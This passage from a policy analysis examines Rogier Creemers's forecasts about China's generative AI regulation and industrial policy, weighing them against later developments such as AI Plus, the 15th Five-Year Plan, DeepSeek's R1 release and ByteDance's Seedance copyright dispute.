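Much of the softening fits his phrase, though he was not talking about the Interim Measures, which were already about half a year old, and he may have judged them differently. The development clauses give companies no enforceable rights. The real-name article was deleted, but the same duty remained in force elsewhere. The fines were small, and Slaughter and May note that regulators can still impose financial penalties under other laws.

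The changes to accuracy, training data and retraining are harder to describe as changes in tone, because they alter what counts as a violation and a company could plan its spending around them. The exemption for models that do not serve the public is the strongest evidence against that description, at least if the draft did cover research and internal use. MERICS gives the examples of models for medical diagnosis and industrial automation, which the Interim Measures now do not cover at all if they are not offered to the public.

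Whether the softening fits Creemers's view depends on what he meant by substance. He probably meant that companies would remain under the regulatory order built since 2020. He can hardly have meant that nothing practical would change, because softer data-export rules also change what companies may do. Providers of public chatbots do remain under that order, since they still have to screen output, file algorithms and pass an assessment. The Carnegie Endowment describes the detailed technical standards that followed as "still highly burdensome", though the standards gave developers a clearer idea of how to comply.

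Zhang's paper argues that Chinese legislation works partly as a signal to companies and local governments of what the central leadership wants, and that this helps them coordinate. If so, the distinction is harder to maintain, because a change of tone can have practical effects of its own. A city government deciding whether to subsidise a model developer could learn more from the promise of "tolerant and cautious" supervision than from the removal of a 100,000 yuan fine.

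## What does he think the rules reveal about the state's priorities, and have events borne him out?

In his 2023 comment for DigiChina, Creemers spent one sentence on political censorship, saying Chinese services would obviously be subject to it, and most of the rest on industrial policy. He predicted that Chinese chatbots would develop alongside existing products and public services and make fewer headlines than Western ones. The government has since promoted AI in industry and public services much as he expected. But Chinese companies have also released general-purpose chatbots and video generators that drew worldwide attention.

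### Cars, toasters and rural clinics

Creemers used Baidu's Ernie chatbot as his example. Western discussion of ChatGPT had focused on its essays, poems, jokes and answers to political questions, which he thought mattered mostly to "the chattering classes". Baidu had announced partnerships with makers of cars and household goods, so he concluded that Chinese services would probably take on more narrowly defined tasks, since "people usually don't ask their car or toaster for relationship advice". He also expected companies to work on priorities in the 14th Five-Year Plan, the national plan for 2021 to 2025. His examples were services for disabled people, and health care and education in poorer rural areas that lack doctors and teachers.

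In Creemers's argument, regulation and industrial policy both push companies towards practical tools, because the government supports such tools and censorship makes open-ended conversation risky. A car assistant that only handles navigation and air conditioning is unlikely to produce anything censors would object to. Zac Haluza, who helped translate the draft, made this incentive explicit in the same forum. He expected developers to aim for regulatory "safe zones" such as industrial, administrative and IT tools, and thought generative AI might finally give China a large market for business software delivered over the internet. The final rules strengthened the incentive by exempting tools that companies do not offer to the public, though an assistant in a family car would still have to comply.

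Creemers inferred the industrial priority from the five-year plan and Baidu's business deals rather than from the April draft, which had only one article in favour of development. He thinks the rules mainly show that the state wants control over online information, and that its aims for the technology have to be learned from other sources.

### What the rectification was for

Creemers wrote about these wider aims in an article for The Wire China (2023), two months before the April draft. In it he called the controls on recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content "merely the latest in a long series of rules" on online information. He did not name the Deep Synthesis Provisions, but he almost certainly had them in mind, since they had taken effect a few weeks earlier. The remark is the closest he is known to have come to commenting on them.

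In *The Great Rectification*, Creemers (2023) lists maintaining control of content as one of six goals of the tech rectification, along with managing macroeconomic risks, addressing new social concerns, correcting market imbalances, reducing foreign risks and supporting technological development. When he listed the goals again for Kalavinka Advisors, he named five and left out content control. He may only have been summarising, or he may have thought content control too old a policy to count as a goal of this campaign.

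He disliked the word "crackdown". The campaign hit consumer platforms such as Alibaba and the ride-hailing company Didi, but barely affected businesses in advanced robotics, biotechnology or corporate software. Several agencies ran it, each with its own agenda, and the market regulator used it to gain funding and prestige. Much of the work was applying existing law to companies that had seemed exempt. Regulators used labour law against the industry's "9-9-6" schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week), and many of the supposedly new rules for financial technology already applied to banks.

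Creemers connected all this to a change in economic strategy. He told Kalavinka Advisors that the government now cared less about outright growth and more about industrial innovation, and wanted a fairer balance between platforms and the people who use them or sell through them. Platforms were to behave as "good corporate citizens". He had explained in The Wire China that this meant bearing the main responsibility for their content and for the effects of their business models, and contributing to the Party's social and economic goals. He expected the new limits and compliance costs to lower their profits permanently, but did not think this was necessarily bad, because the dominant platforms had left little room for start-ups.

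The government expects much the same of a company like Baidu under the generative AI rules. The company is responsible for what its chatbot produces, and the government hopes the chatbot will also help car makers and hospitals.

Angela Huyue Zhang, the legal scholar who later described the Interim Measures as helping AI companies, explains the campaign differently in *Agility Over Stability* (2022). She argues that China's top leaders hold most of the power but lack information, and that their support for the platforms, lobbying by companies and inertia among regulators delayed regulation until a crisis loomed.

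AI companies should expect lasting duties and a milder official manner if Creemers is right, or leniency until something goes badly wrong if Zhang is. The relaxed treatment of generative AI since 2023 fits both accounts. The milder manner began before the CAC published its April draft. Creemers noted at the time that in January 2023 the Party secretary of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, promised regulation "with forgiveness and prudence". This is probably another translation of the stock phrase that appears in the Interim Measures as "tolerant and cautious".

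### AI Plus

Creemers predicted that the government would treat generative AI much as it had treated the internet, as something to add to existing industries. The best evidence for this forecast is "AI Plus", a directive on spreading AI through the economy that the State Council published on 26 August 2025. Trivium China, a consultancy, considers it China's most detailed plan on the subject to date. Its name recalls the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* explains that the earlier policy moved existing activities such as restaurant orders online, and that AI was only the eleventh item under it.

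The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, extends the policy to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, to which Creemers did not contribute, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Paul Triolo wrote that AI Plus now links AI to science, industry, culture, public services and governance. Gruzer (2026), in *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan*, reports adoption targets and a one-trillion-yuan venture capital fund for AI, robotics and other new technologies.

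Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argued in the forum that, with such support, the state rarely has to order a company to build a particular model, because it can make its preferred choice the cheapest. The AI developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese-made chips before the plan was final, because public-sector contracts in effect required it. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products when government bodies compare bids. Creemers, in his remark to Times Higher Education about supporting the government's goals, described the relationship more as an obligation.

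Cars are a less straightforward case. Zhang noted in the 2026 forum that driverless taxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while American regulators had allowed commercial services in only six. Local governments had set up test zones and worked out rules on liability and insurance. This shows the state removing obstacles to a practical use of AI in a sector it considers strategic. But Creemers was writing about language models inside ordinary cars and appliances, which are a different technology from driverless taxis.

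Plans and subsidies are also better evidence of what officials want than of what people use. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China cited an estimate that about 28 per cent of Chinese organisations' computing is done in the cloud, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States, because state-owned companies and government agencies have tended to run their own data centres. That is an obstacle to the software market Haluza hoped for. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, thought the new plan's emphasis on companies was a tacit admission that China still struggles to turn research into products. The most specific part of Creemers's forecast, that language models would improve care in villages without a doctor, remains the least tested, and none of this evidence shows that it has happened.

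### The general-purpose models

Creemers was wrong to expect Chinese AI to attract less attention. DeepSeek, a start-up founded in 2023, released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Like Alibaba's and ByteDance's chatbots, it answers questions on almost anything. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under a licence that lets anyone download, change and sell the model.

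The government also came to support open-source AI. In its 2026 work report, it credited Chinese models with leading the world's open-source AI ecosystem and promised to support open-source developers, Chorzempa noted in the DigiChina forum. The new five-year plan also encourages researchers to explore paths towards "general-purpose" AI. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the forum, read this as a modest commitment. In her view, officials mention more general systems as a longer-term goal but want companies to concentrate on what AI can do now.

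Creemers seems to have assumed that companies wanting AI for particular tasks would build it for those tasks. Instead, developers trained general models and then adapted them. The same model can write a poem, summarise a contract or answer a driver's question, so a government that wants AI in every industry has good reason to welcome general models. His forecast holds up better as a claim about products than about the models underneath. Chorzempa, too, reports a common view that Chinese companies are following the American leaders closely and concentrating on spreading open models widely, while the Americans race towards artificial general intelligence. But Creemers also said that the Chinese market would be less "headline-grabbing", which proved wrong however one reads the forecast.

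By the time of the Kalavinka Advisors interview, he was paying more attention to company size. He said the government worried about a few large platforms dominating the market for data, but also needed companies big enough to run large data centres and complex AI models. He thought publicly funded computing power might help smaller firms compete.

### Seedance and the limits of enforcement

Soon after ByteDance released its consumer video generator, Seedance 2.0, in China, a clip made with it showed likenesses of the actors Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. Six Hollywood studios demanded that ByteDance stop training on copyrighted material and block users from generating clips based on it, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

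Creemers commented to CNN during this dispute, probably for *China's latest AI is so good it's spooked Hollywood* (2026), published on 20 February. The full headline includes the question of whether China's technology sector would "pump the brakes". Leiden University quotes only one sentence of his comment, on growing capability and potential harm, which could be about fraud or fake news as easily as copyright.

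ByteDance slowed down only briefly. It added Seedance 2.0 to its video-editing app CapCut in many countries, and on 31 July it launched a successor. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) advertises clips of up to 30 seconds and editing tools for professional film and advertising work. Such work is closer to the industrial applications Creemers had in mind, though people also use the model for entertainment.

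Chinese law already covered much of what the studios complained about. It bans infringing intellectual property in training, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions require a service that edits faces or voices to prompt its users to get the consent of the person shown. Yet Zhang wrote in the 2026 forum that regulators were treating generative AI as permissively as they had treated the early internet economy, stepping in only when problems became highly visible and politically important.

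Within days of DeepSeek's chatbot becoming famous, users found that it would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The refusal confirms Creemers's forecast about political content, which he considered too obvious to argue for, though it does not show how far censorship extends to less obvious subjects. The CAC also polices how people use these tools. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* reports that the CAC removed more than 540,000 AI-generated items before the Lunar New Year of 2026. The article suggests that the government is tightening controls on misinformation while promoting generated video to boost online commerce. Irene Zhang, a ChinaTalk writer, doubts that the labels on such content do much to protect users and suspects they may let platforms avoid responsibility.

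So "lax" describes enforcement that protects film studios better than enforcement that protects the Party. This roughly fits Creemers's account, in which the state wants both political control and industrial growth, and a foreign studio's copyright serves neither.

Creemers wrote in The Wire China that the authorities had not made clear how they would supervise the registered recommendation algorithms. He was more critical of how the CAC punished companies. When the market regulator fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan, it published detailed legal reasoning. The CAC fined Didi 8 billion yuan for data violations going back to 2015, six years before the relevant law appeared. Triolo had suggested in the 2023 forum that the generative AI rules would at first serve mainly as a deterrent. An agency that may punish old conduct under a new law can deter companies without inspecting them often, so a shortage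 of published penalties may not mean that companies feel free to ignore the rules.

### Whether content still comes first

*China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, an April 2025 report by Qiao-Franco and van Beek, supports part of this picture. Creemers did not write it, but he has directed a project on China and cybersecurity at the LeidenAsiaCentre, for which it was written. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call China's approach "prudent but accommodative", with economic development as the clear priority and safety as a condition for it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it can cover a faulty product, a biased algorithm and a threat to the state. They also report that the State Council had planned to submit a general AI law to the legislature in 2023 and again in 2024, but that economic problems took priority.

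The legislature instead made a smaller change by amending the Cybersecurity Law. A new article on AI, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, as well as ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not list forbidden content, but the law's older provisions on online information still apply. The amendment therefore adds a development policy to the existing system of content control.

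Regulators moved further from Creemers's starting point in April 2026, when they issued rules on human-like AI companions. The CAC's December 2025 draft repeated the usual bans on content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, but its main subject was emotional dependence, which a companion can cause without saying anything a censor would object to. The draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a member of staff take over if a user spoke of suicide. Creemers had counted "emerging social concerns" among the aims of the rectification, with child protection as one example, so his wider work accounts for these rules better than his forum comment does.
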